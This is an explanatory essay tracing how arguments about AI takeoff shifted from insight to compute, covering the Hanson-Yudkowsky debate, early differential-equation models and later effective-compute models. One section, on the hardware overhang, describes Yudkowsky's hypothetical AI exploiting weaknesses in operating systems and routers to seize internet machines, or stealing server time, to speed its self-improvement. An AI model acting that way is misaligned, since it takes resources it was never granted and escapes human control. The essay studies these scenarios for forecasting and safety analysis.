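# From insight to compute: how the main variable in AI takeoff arguments changed between 2008 and 2026

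## What is AI takeoff, and what could drive it?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being somewhat useful to being far more capable than people. Nobody knows how long it would last, or whether it would happen inside a single project or across the whole economy. Researchers disagree about what would drive it. Some point to better ideas about how to build a mind, others to accumulated knowledge, to copies of human brains run as software, or to more computing power.

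The best-known early debate about AI takeoff was between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a later technical report by Yudkowsky. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a takeoff that happens inside one project within hours to weeks. Computing hardware played a minor part in both men's arguments, but it is the main factor in most of the formal models that researchers have built since the rise of deep learning.

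### Good's argument

The underlying idea dates back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

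That conclusion requires the step to repeat. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a first AI creating a second and the second creating a third, each better than its predecessor at AI research and at other things. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, and Ord applies the term even when people still do nearly all the work or the gains soon fizzle out.

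The improvements might well shrink toward nothing. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the second manages only a 5% improvement, the third 2.5%, and so on. The machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% better than the first. If every round yields 10% and takes the same time, the result is ordinary exponential growth. The growth rate rises only if the gains get larger from round to round or the rounds get shorter, and that rising rate is roughly what people mean by an explosion. Good's reasoning shows that a feedback loop exists, but the loop's strength depends on facts about AI research that his reasoning does not supply. The later literature is largely an attempt to find them.

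### When, how fast, and how local

People often use the word "takeoff" to cover several separate questions, including when it starts and how fast it goes. Someone could expect human-level AI only after 2100 and still think it would overtake humanity within a week of arriving, or expect it next year and think decades of gradual change would follow.

Takeoff speed is hard to define because people measure different things. Yudkowsky was concerned with how quickly an AI's ability to solve problems and produce inventions would rise, and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Hanson looked at the growth of the world economy. He thought history suggests that a transition lasting several years will start some time in the next century and lead to growth a hundred to a thousand times faster than today's. If the world economy now doubles about every sixteen years, it would double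 every two months at a hundred times the current rate, and every six days at a thousand times. Hanson's takeoff is therefore slow only in comparison with Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed more sharply about whether takeoff would be local, with one project pulling far ahead of the rest of the world, or whether the whole economy would speed up together. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario, while Hanson objected to the "local" part. Hanson could imagine many AI developers sharing technical standards, copying from one another and selling to real customers. Their whole sector might grow very quickly without any of them getting far in front. He drew on earlier transitions for comparison. Britain dominated the world for a time after the Industrial Revolution began there, but industrial know-how leaked and others caught up. Humans gained an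 enormous lead over chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy what the first humans had learned.

If one project gets so far ahead that nobody can restrain it, the aims built into its system matter more than almost anything else. If growth is spread widely, markets, laws and rival developers still have some influence on the outcome. Knowing how fast takeoff will be is not enough to tell which of these situations to prepare for.

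### Four candidate drivers

An insight, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems much easier to solve. His example is calculus, which lets someone quickly solve physics problems that would otherwise each have to be worked out separately. In AI, the most important insights are better ideas for the algorithms a machine uses to learn, remember and reason. A project that found a deep one might improve nearly everything its system does. Hanson accepted that insights exist but thought their scope varies enormously, with a few that help almost everywhere and many that help only in a narrow area.

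Mental content is the knowledge and skills that a mind holds, as distinct from the design that learns and uses them. It includes facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and skills, such as filling in a tax return. Hanson's example in 2008 was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko, his earlier self-modifying program, that researchers overrate a system's architecture (its basic design) and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If Lenat was right, AI improves as people accumulate a great many small pieces of content, which developers can trade or copy.

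An emulation, or "em", is a scanned human brain run as software. Its makers have to scan the brain in enough detail and run the scan on a computer, but they do not have to understand how the brain thinks. If they scan one skilled programmer and run a thousand copies, they have a thousand skilled programmers without having to train each one. Hanson first called these copies "bots", then suggested "ems" in the discussion under his post, and Yudkowsky agreed to use it.

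Content and emulation, which readers often confuse, would drive growth in different ways. Hanson argued that both were important, and an emulation comes with content, since a scanned accountant knows accountancy. But a machine of artificial design gains new abilities when it gains content, whereas a new emulation can do only what the scanned person could, so growth comes from running many such workers, running them faster and making each one cheaper. Hanson also kept the two apart in his emulation scenario of November 2008, which assumed that no other kind of machine intelligence existed.

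Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. A program that does one clerk's work on one computer will do the work of ten clerks on ten computers, without anyone having a new idea. Developers can also use more compute to create a more capable system.

These drivers interact. Emulations need a lot of compute, and how fast hardware costs fall determines when they become cheaper than human workers. A new insight may let a system learn the same content with less compute. Anyone who argues that takeoff has one main driver is therefore claiming that this driver is scarce and that the others will follow once it is available.

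### How researchers count compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is given in FLOP per second, and the total compute a job uses is given in FLOP. A chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, and 10,000 such chips perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ in the same time.

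The effect of total compute depends on how it is used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes training compute, used to create a model, from inference compute, used to run it, and experimental compute, used to test research ideas. More training compute tends to give a more capable model. More inference compute gives more copies of the same model, or faster ones, and more experimental compute lets researchers test more ideas.

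So the claim that compute will limit takeoff could mean that nobody can afford to train the next model, that there are too few chips to run a large workforce of AI researchers, or that those researchers would sit idle waiting for experiments to finish. Tadepalli models only inference compute, the second of these, and acknowledges that the results therefore cannot show whether shortages of the other two kinds would prevent an explosion.

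These calculations represent the effect of new ideas as gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that less compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method trains a model to the same test score with a third of the FLOP, training efficiency has tripled. The efficiency of running a model can improve at a different rate.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a laboratory used 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model last year. This year it has 10 times as many chips, so it can use 10²⁵ FLOP in the same number of days. Its researchers have also found methods that are 3 times as efficient. The laboratory can now train a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with last year's methods, so its effective compute has grown 30-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications count equally, the chips account for about two-thirds of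 that growth and the better methods for the rest.

In recent takeoff models, as Ord shows, the amount of AI labour is the compute used for AI research multiplied by how efficiently the AI runs on it. Efficiency gains can therefore increase the supply of AI labour without any new chips, and that labour can be used to look for further gains. If this loop is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating while compute and human researchers are held constant, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

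Multiplying chips by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute is convenient, but it assumes that 30 times the chips with no new ideas is equivalent to the original number of chips with ideas that are 30 times as efficient. That is reasonable when an idea reduces the compute needed for a known task, but much less reasonable when it makes possible something the old method would not have done with any amount of compute. Tadepalli finds the same problem in the standard growth model, which adds up all research effort as one quantity. Taken literally, the model implies that some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The kind of insight that interested Yudkowsky in 2008 may be of either type, but effective compute accounts well only for insights that reduce the compute needed for a known task.

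Finally, a hardware overhang is a stock of existing computing power that a new AI program could use at once. Yudkowsky pictured "a big bucket o' resources behind a locked door", and had in mind the poorly defended computers on the internet. If a program as capable as a human researcher needs 1,000 chips to run, and its makers have a million suitable chips available, they can run a thousand copies on the first day. Had the same program appeared when only 10,000 chips were available, they could have run ten. When AI arrives is a separate question from how fast it takes off, but the first affects the second. A late breakthrough in ideas may lead to a more abrupt takeoff than an early one because more hardware is already available.

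### From 1965 to 2026

The works that matter most for the change from insight to compute fall in this order:

- **1965:** Good publishes the argument for an intelligence explosion.
- **1985 to 2003:** Ray Solomonoff, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil write differential equations for such an explosion. In Solomonoff's and Moravec's versions, AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips.
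- **1994:** Hanson publishes an essay on a world in which emulations come before other forms of AI.
- **2008:** Hanson and Yudkowsky debate on Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December.
- **2013:** The debate appears as a book, together with Yudkowsky's report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.
- **2023:** Tom Davidson publishes a model of takeoff built around effective compute.
- **2025:** Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and the AI Futures Project use growth equations from economics to study AI that improves AI.
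- **2026:** Ord examines which equations of this kind produce an explosion, and Tadepalli estimates whether software progress is fast enough for one.

Solomonoff and Moravec included hardware in the feedback loop years before the 2008 debate, and several of the newest models hold hardware constant to see what software can do without more of it. But the quantity that most modellers put at the centre did change. In 2008, Yudkowsky's case rested chiefly on insight and on a machine's ability to rewrite itself, and Hanson's on content and copied minds. A modeller in 2023 could start from computation, measured in FLOP, and treat ideas as a multiplier. The question is which disputes of 2008 became clearer once people could attach numbers to them, and which dropped out of the argument because nobody could express them in FLOP.

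## Why did Yudkowsky give hardware a small part in 2008?

In 2008 Yudkowsky believed that the world already had enough computing power to run a machine mind, but that nobody understood how to build one. Several people before him had used the rate of improvement in computers to estimate when one would match the human brain, and expected AI to arrive around then or soon after. Yudkowsky had argued from faster computers himself in the 1990s, so in 2008 he was partly correcting his own earlier work.

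### Forecasts that began with the price of computers

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out the forecasters' reasoning in three steps. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, so processing power greater than the brain's will be cheap within several decades. Once that happens, somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Much depends on the second step, because someone could own a powerful enough computer without knowing how to program a mind on it.

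In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec used Moore's law to forecast that the supercomputers of 2008 would have the processing power of a human brain. In the 1993 essay that popularised the word "singularity", Vernor Vinge called it "probably foolish" to expect human-level AI before the hardware was as powerful as a brain. He allowed one far-fetched exception, a human-level AI that ran slowly on less powerful hardware.

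Hardware played a second part in some of these forecasts. Once machines could do research, they could help design better computers, which would make them better researchers, in a version of Good's loop that included hardware.

### Computers that speed up computer research

In the simplest version, researchers take 18 months to design computers twice as fast as the current ones. If the researchers are programs running on those computers, each new generation also doubles the speed at which they think. The next doubling still takes them 18 months of thinking, but only 9 months by the calendar, and the two after that take 4.5 and 2.25 months. The intervals sum to 18 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 36 months, at which point computers would be infinitely fast.

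In that series the researchers speed up only at the end of each doubling. If their speed S instead rises continuously with the computers' speed, then dS/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × S², and S becomes infinite after 18 / ln 2 months, or about 26. S would stay finite if its growth rate were proportional to S rather than S², because it would then grow exponentially.

Yudkowsky opened his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" with this argument. The version quoted in a blog post titled *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity* starts with a doubling time of two years, so the doublings would sum to four years. He combined this with an estimate of the brain's processing power to get the year 2021. The same year, Leitl (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, denied that computer power was doubling every two years. He wrote that memory bandwidth was hardly improving, and he expected progress to come in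 jumps until chipmaking reached its physical limits.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already brought money into the loop. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the yearly spending on AI hardware. Then

dc/dt = R·x

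d(ln x)/dt = A·c

According to the first equation, spending adds machine researchers, and it adds them faster as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that, with the community held at its starting size, x would double every four years. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives

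dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

and the square has returned. A value of R = 1 means that one year's spending, at the starting prices, buys machines equal to the whole human community. In that case c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With R = 0.1 it takes 11.11 years and with R = 0.01 it takes 21.51, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the explosion less than fivefold.

Solomonoff also put dollar figures on the model. He guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost about $10 million in 1985. He allowed 10,000 such machines for the computer science community, which would have cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. Someone spending $10 million a year from then on would have R = 0.1 and reach the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He thought the infinity meant that the equations break down near that point, and he expected the community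 to grow at least a hundredfold in those years.

Solomonoff thought the "most critical bottleneck" was a general theory of problem solving, which might take from one to 50 years to find. The hardware loop would take over only after somebody had found it.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tested how strong the loop has to be. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and assumed at first that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = exp(W). If people working at a steady pace produce all the knowledge, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all of it, knowledge grows at a rate set by their speed (dW/dt = V), and V becomes infinite in finite time. If both contribute, progress looks like Moore's law for a long time, then accelerates, and V again becomes infinite in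 finite time.

Moravec thought V = exp(W) too optimistic, because new inventions often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. He weakened the assumption step by step, but the infinity remained with V = exp(√W) and even with V = W², which he got by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge. The curve became an ordinary exponential only at V = W.

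Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a milder model by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In it, knowledge and computer speed increase each other, while the resources that the world devotes to computing grow exponentially on their own. This produces a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but nothing ever becomes infinite. Sandberg found it unclear why those resources should not also grow with knowledge, since any such feedback would make growth infinite again. Kurzweil thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential.

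Better software had a modest role in these models. For Moravec, an algorithm that gave the same result with half the computation was the same kind of gain as a more compact circuit. Effective compute, a measure applied to deep learning much later, uses the same accounting.

### Second thoughts about faster chips

Yudkowsky backed away from his own hardware argument within two years. In September 1998, after Hanson quoted the essay on a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He wrote that nothing guaranteed the 18-month doublings would continue forever, or that AIs would have the same abilities as human researchers. Above all, he had left out nanotechnology, quantum computing, and gains in intelligence rather than just speed.

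In the same message he claimed that existing hardware was enough. With computing power equal to a brain's and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could produce an AI with more than human scientific ability within five years. With much less computing power, drawn from a substantial fraction of the internet of the day, he thought it might take ten. He concluded that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996". He based this on confidence in his own ability as a programmer, which is not evidence that anyone else could check.

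By 2008, Yudkowsky thought his old question about computers doing the research sounded "horrifyingly naive." He kept one idea from it, that the future contains a feedback loop which the past lacked.

### From optimisation to "flatline or FOOM"

Yudkowsky made the main case in two posts of 1 and 2 December 2008, "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", both in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He split an AI's rate of progress into three factors. Optimisation slope is how many good improvements are within reach and how good they are. Optimisation resources are the hardware, sensory data and trials available for finding them. Optimisation efficiency is how well the system uses those resources, which depends on the mind's design and knowledge.

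He then gave three reasons to expect jumps. Improvements come in cascades, where one discovery makes another easier, as understanding gravity helps with understanding a coiled spring. They also come in cycles, where the output of a process becomes its next input. A nuclear chain reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 further neutrons and grows if it leads to 1.0006, although the individual atoms behave the same way in both cases. The third reason is that an insight lets a mind skip most of the search for a solution.

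The last ingredient is recursion. Suppose somebody asks an AI for a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses X for its own memory. If it finds a better algorithm, it can install it and approach the next task with a better memory. Yudkowsky argued that people have never done anything like this. Evolution built the human brain, the brain produced science, and scientists and engineers produced bridges, but building bridges did not improve the brain's wiring. Farming fed more inventors, but it did not change their brain circuitry either.

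A bond shows the effect of the loop. If it pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, she has received $30 after three years, and the total follows y = m·t. If she buys more bonds with each payment, the payments grow with the total, so the equation becomes dy/dt = m·y and its solution is the exponential e^(mt). In general, recursion replaces y = f(t), where progress depends on elapsed time, with dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. Ord starts from equations of the same type. Yudkowsky doubted that their solutions could describe a real self-improving AI, and used the equations only to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue.

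Yudkowsky took his evidence from history. Natural selection, working with roughly constant strength and no insight, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains then stayed much the same while knowledge and production grew exponentially or faster, though in a postscript he became less sure about knowledge. He reasoned that if unchanging brains could produce such growth, a mind that improved along with its own products should either far outpace that curve or get almost nowhere.

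Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement that soon stopped. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never improve again. Eurisko modified some of its own rules and they worked better for a while, but then the improvement stopped. Yudkowsky saw only a "soft-takeoff keyhole" between that outcome and an explosion. A soft takeoff would require the difficulty of further improvements to rise at exactly the rate that cancels the AI's growing ability. He therefore concluded, "From our perspective it should either flatline or FOOM."

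One objection is that a clever designer takes the easy improvements first, so an AI might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution did not. Yudkowsky listed this among the "small conceivable loopholes", and in "Hard Takeoff" he asked why the easy improvements should run out at or below the human level instead of far above it. That question can't be settled from the history he relied on, because hominid evolution is evidence about returns on the way up to the human level, for a process that had no insight. Whether the keyhole is narrow also depends on the shape of f(y), which later modellers could examine mathematically.

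Yudkowsky named outcomes that should not happen if he was right. In one, programmers push an AI that does little self-modification up to the level of an average person, then a very smart person, then somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings. Years later, in a written debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he still expected an abrupt takeoff, with economic growth staying near 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies.

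### Why he thought software mattered more

In "Hard Takeoff" Yudkowsky wrote that hardware improvement is "in some ways the least interesting factor here". His reasons came from biology, chess and a guess about how much computing a mind needs.

Yudkowsky's biological reason was a comparison with chimpanzees. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Yet people can do things chimpanzees cannot do at all, and four chimpanzees together cannot do what one person can, even though their combined brains are about as large as a big human brain. Yudkowsky concluded that software improvements "almost certainly completely dominate" hardware in this case. He suspected that human brains grew because better wiring had made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. When he introduced his 2013 report on the website LessWrong,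 he presented this as a new idea, saying that brain growth shows rising returns on brain size, presumably because the wiring improved.

But the comparison alone doesn't show how much of the large gain in ability came from better design and how much from the modest increase in brain size. Yudkowsky also used the same facts to argue that extra hardware helps a lot when the software is good, because mental ability had risen to the human level without exponentially more processing power. He admitted that such analogies are "always fraught", since people may have little more raw mental power than chimpanzees and just waste less of it.

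In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff had argued that multiplying a machine's capacity by n raises its scientific output by much more than n, because the parts of one large machine can share everything in detail, while separate scientists have to talk. Yudkowsky also thought that one large mind would outperform many small ones exchanging words. Solomonoff took this as a reason to value additional hardware more, but Yudkowsky concluded that what matters is how a mind is organised.

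Yudkowsky's second reason came from chess. Garry Kasparov and the IBM computer Deep Blue played at a similar level, but Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of moves while Kasparov relied on the game's regularities. If a program only searches, its strength grows linearly as its computing power grows exponentially. So the value of hardware depends on the algorithm. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc, Lenat's collection of hand-entered knowledge, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

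In another post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked how much chip progress would slow if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998. He did not know, but thought that anyone who expected progress to drop back to the 1998 pace, measured in transistors added per unit of time, would be "way off base". If he was right, faster computers help engineers only a little in designing faster ones, as long as human brains do most of the thinking.

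Yudkowsky's guess about computing needs matters most, because it determines whether anyone has to wait for better hardware. In a comment on one of Hanson's posts on 2 December 2008, he agreed that Moravec had been more or less right about how powerful the computers of 2008 would be, but suspected that Moravec had overestimated the computing power a human-level mind needs. He thought that someone who knew how might build such a mind on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, and that a superintelligent designer could do it on a substantially smaller one.

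Yudkowsky gave two reasons. He thought the brain, as a product of evolution, was not very cleverly designed. He also noted that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran at about two billion cycles a second, some 20 million times faster. Because neurons are so slow, any mental process that takes one second has to finish in about a hundred successive steps. He suspected that much of the brain's parallel processing, in which it does many things at once, made up for this slowness and would be unnecessary on a faster machine.

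But his figure was "just a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it", and he acknowledged that, given the poor state of AI theory, there was no evidence against Moravec's figure. This estimate is the weakest support in his case for discounting hardware, yet the case depends heavily on it. If a mind needs a warehouse full of machines rather than a desktop, insight is no longer the only missing ingredient, because whoever has it must also obtain the machines.

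### A sudden supply of machines

Yudkowsky still gave hardware a role in 2008 as an overhang, a supply of existing machines that an AI could seize all at once. He imagined an AI that runs on a cluster of a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. So it studies the code of operating systems and routers, finds the weaknesses, and takes over every online machine it can break into. It may also rent machines legally, if it finds work that pays for them.

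Yudkowsky supposed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make a self-improving AI improve only ten times as fast. Even then, fifty years of work would take five. Each later improvement to the code would also run on the larger hardware, and so lead to more further improvements than before. He compared this to piling up uranium. The atoms follow the same rules in a pile of any size, but a neutron in a larger pile is more likely to hit another atom before it escapes, and at some size the reaction sustains itself. An AI could cross that threshold in minutes. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while an AI that succeeded might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

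Yudkowsky cared a good deal about how much hardware existed, but found its steady improvement from year to year uninteresting. In a post of 3 December he also described how his scenario could fail. An AI might already use huge amounts of hardware, or make poor use of extra machines, and depend on its programmers for progress because it cannot modify itself well. Giving such an AI a hundred times as many computers would not be enough to set off an intelligence explosion. He called this case less likely than the explosive one, but his analysis did not rule it out.

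### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated the case in terms of investment. The central question became the return on "cognitive reinvestment". A system spends computing power or better algorithms on thinking, which yields larger minds, faster minds or better designs that it can spend again. In this version, a mind can invest in both hardware and software.

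Yudkowsky described the possible outcomes with k, the multiplication factor of a chain reaction. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". For example, if each investment of effort returns only its natural logarithm, 1,000 units of effort yield about 6.908. Reinvesting that yields log(1,006.908), or about 6.915, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, without confirmation. If k is far above 1, the result is an explosion.

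The speed of the returns matters as well as their size. Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942, had k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky called an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing servers, without having to build chip factories. This gives a better reason to discount new hardware than any in the 2008 posts, because building a factory takes far longer than rewriting a program, however much the chips would eventually help.

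According to the report, Deep Blue ran at about 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second and had a chess rating of around 2,700. Deep Rybka 3 later reached 3,202 on a machine with about a fifth of that speed, so better algorithms had more than made up for the missing hardware. But Yudkowsky also noted that a fixed program's rating rises only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially. A later analysis from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy extends the point to algorithms by showing that chess ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while both computing power and algorithmic performance grew exponentially.

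On that reading, heavy investment in thinking brings only modest gains, which favours a fizzle. But a lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64%, and each equal rise in rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Whether returns on intelligence diminish therefore depends partly on how intelligence is measured, and chess results do not show which measure is right for research.

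Yudkowsky also returned to Moore's law, this time more seriously. He recalled asking Kurzweil why his chart of computing power stayed on the same trend after machines had become a billion times as powerful as the human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky replied in the report that the pace of chip progress depends on the engineers, so faster engineers should speed it up. He considered minds running a million times as fast as ours, which in about 21 hours would experience as much time as passed between Socrates and Alan Turing, and argued that it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to design the next chip.

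Here he wrote out the argument he had called naive in 2008, including the sum of 18, 9 and 4.5 months and the equation behind it. He still did not accept it as a numerical forecast, but he accepted its qualitative lesson that chips should improve much faster once the researchers run on them, unless designing chips happened to become far harder at that moment.

Yudkowsky also did not expect a single law to fit everything, because chess, chips, evolution and economic growth had all followed different curves. He proposed explaining each curve by its causes, for example by working out how chess programs improve with computing power and with the total time engineers spend on the algorithms. He left that work as an open problem. A decade later, modellers of AI progress also used computing power and accumulated research effort as inputs.

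## What did Hanson and Shulman think would drive takeoff?

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed about how likely one hand-coded AI was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In a post dated 18 November 2008, included in his collection with Yudkowsky, Hanson put the chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson thought that complex things improve through many small gains by many people, so he saw little chance that one project would find an idea good enough to leave everyone else behind. Carl Shulman accepted much of what Hanson wrote about emulations, but argued that a project with enough computers could still outrun the world, and described the process with an equation.

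### Thousands of small insights

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve each other, and he led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

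Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed some key idea. He thought that even traveling forward in time to see modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool also needs "thousands of small insights", which usually build up among a large community of people who make and use it.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count as recursive self-improvement, because a mouse speeds up a programmer's work but doesn't change the programmer's brain. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence about people who improve their tools, but weaker evidence about a program that can rewrite the part of itself that does the inventing.

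In February 2010 Hanson applied the same reasoning to minds by comparing them with cities. The land around New York, without the buildings, was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city brings people together. Anyone who could create the same pattern on another fifty-mile square would earn trillions. Yet nobody expects a theorist to manage this by discovering a deep theory of cities, because a city works well mostly through "getting lots of details right", and the details depend on one another. Hanson thought the same of minds, so he expected them to improve gradually. In the 2011 live debate Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a function and a few major systems that work together. In making these comparisons, both men assumed their own answers to the question they disagreed about, which was how many separate improvements it takes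 to make a mind much better.

Hanson had firmer support in research on innovation. He read it as showing that most value comes from many small innovations, and that even the few ideas of wide scope usually need many small ones. He also pointed to the arrival of humans, farming and industry. None of these changes at first let the world support many more people, but each made that number grow faster. He concluded that all three were mainly better ways of spreading innovations. Three events are a small sample, and in 2013 he called them a "useful, if weak" guide to what might cause the next jump in growth.

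### What a machine has to know

Hanson thought most small gains in AI would be pieces of knowledge. He defended Lenat's Cyc project on 1 December 2008, after Yudkowsky had written that Lenat was wasting his life on it. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha had argued in 1993 that content was the "bottleneck or chokepoint" for AI, and said they changed Cyc's code only when new knowledge would not fit. Hanson reasoned that if researchers overrate architecture, a takeoff that depends on better architecture is less plausible. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat thought. But Cyc seemed to hold such a small fraction of common sense that he saw little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

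Yudkowsky replied that Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed testing a program by replacing all its English names with random strings and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as before, while Cyc might only be able to count and check some simple logic. Hanson answered that a person who replaced every word with a random string could not hold a conversation, so people who plainly know things would also fail the test. That is a fair reply about conversation, but people can also see an apple and pick it up, and Yudkowsky complained that Cyc could neither sense nor act.

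Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they knew. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs of different design would each form a concept of an apple that the other could not read, so a developer would find it easier to let a new system learn from examples than to import another system's knowledge. Hanson replied that almost every new technology begins in a confusing variety of styles and then settles on standards, after which groups that share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch. If AI developers could share content like this, one developer's gain would soon help the others, and takeoff would not be local.

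Hanson's idea of content also included anything in an architecture that helps it pay attention to the right patterns. A baby gets much of this from its genes, and its parents then direct its attention and tell it things. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. He thought developers would have to find a way for machines to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows.

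### Copied minds and a faster economy

Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive before directly programmed minds. Most of the older AI researchers thought that programming a mind directly was many decades away, while trends suggested that emulation would take about two to six decades. In his post "Emulations Go Foom" (22 November 2008), he worked through the decisions investors and engineers would face.

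The cost of trying to build advanced AI has to fall before takeoff can begin. A trillion-dollar project with a 1% chance of success might be worth it to society, but no investor who controls that much money would believe in it. If the project cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and others would learn from their failures what to avoid.

Once an emulation works, the cost of running it has to fall below the wages of the people it could replace, after allowing for its speed. Suppose the first working emulation needs $10 million of computing a year to do the work of an accountant who earns $100,000. At that price it has almost no commercial use. If its makers cut the computation it needs to a hundredth, and the price of computing halves, the yearly cost drops to $50,000 and they can start selling. In Hanson's scenario, both better software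 and cheaper hardware therefore affect when emulations begin to matter.

Hanson expected engineers to easily cut the computing needed to run a brain emulation by several factors of ten, after which further cuts would be hard to find. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who could cut it a thousandfold without driving the emulation insane would also know enough to make it smarter. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably copy the brain in far more detail than necessary. Engineers can find needless detail by trial and error, without a theory of thought, so his reply explains the early cuts but not obviously the later ones.

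Hanson doubted that the leading project would be much more than a year ahead. He could not imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals could copy a success. The team with the first working emulation might not be the first to sell one, and an early seller might later lose to a cheaper rival. He thought success would depend on thousands of production details and on relations with suppliers and regulators, as well as on key insights. Selling emulations would risk leaks, but he thought no team could resist the revenue.

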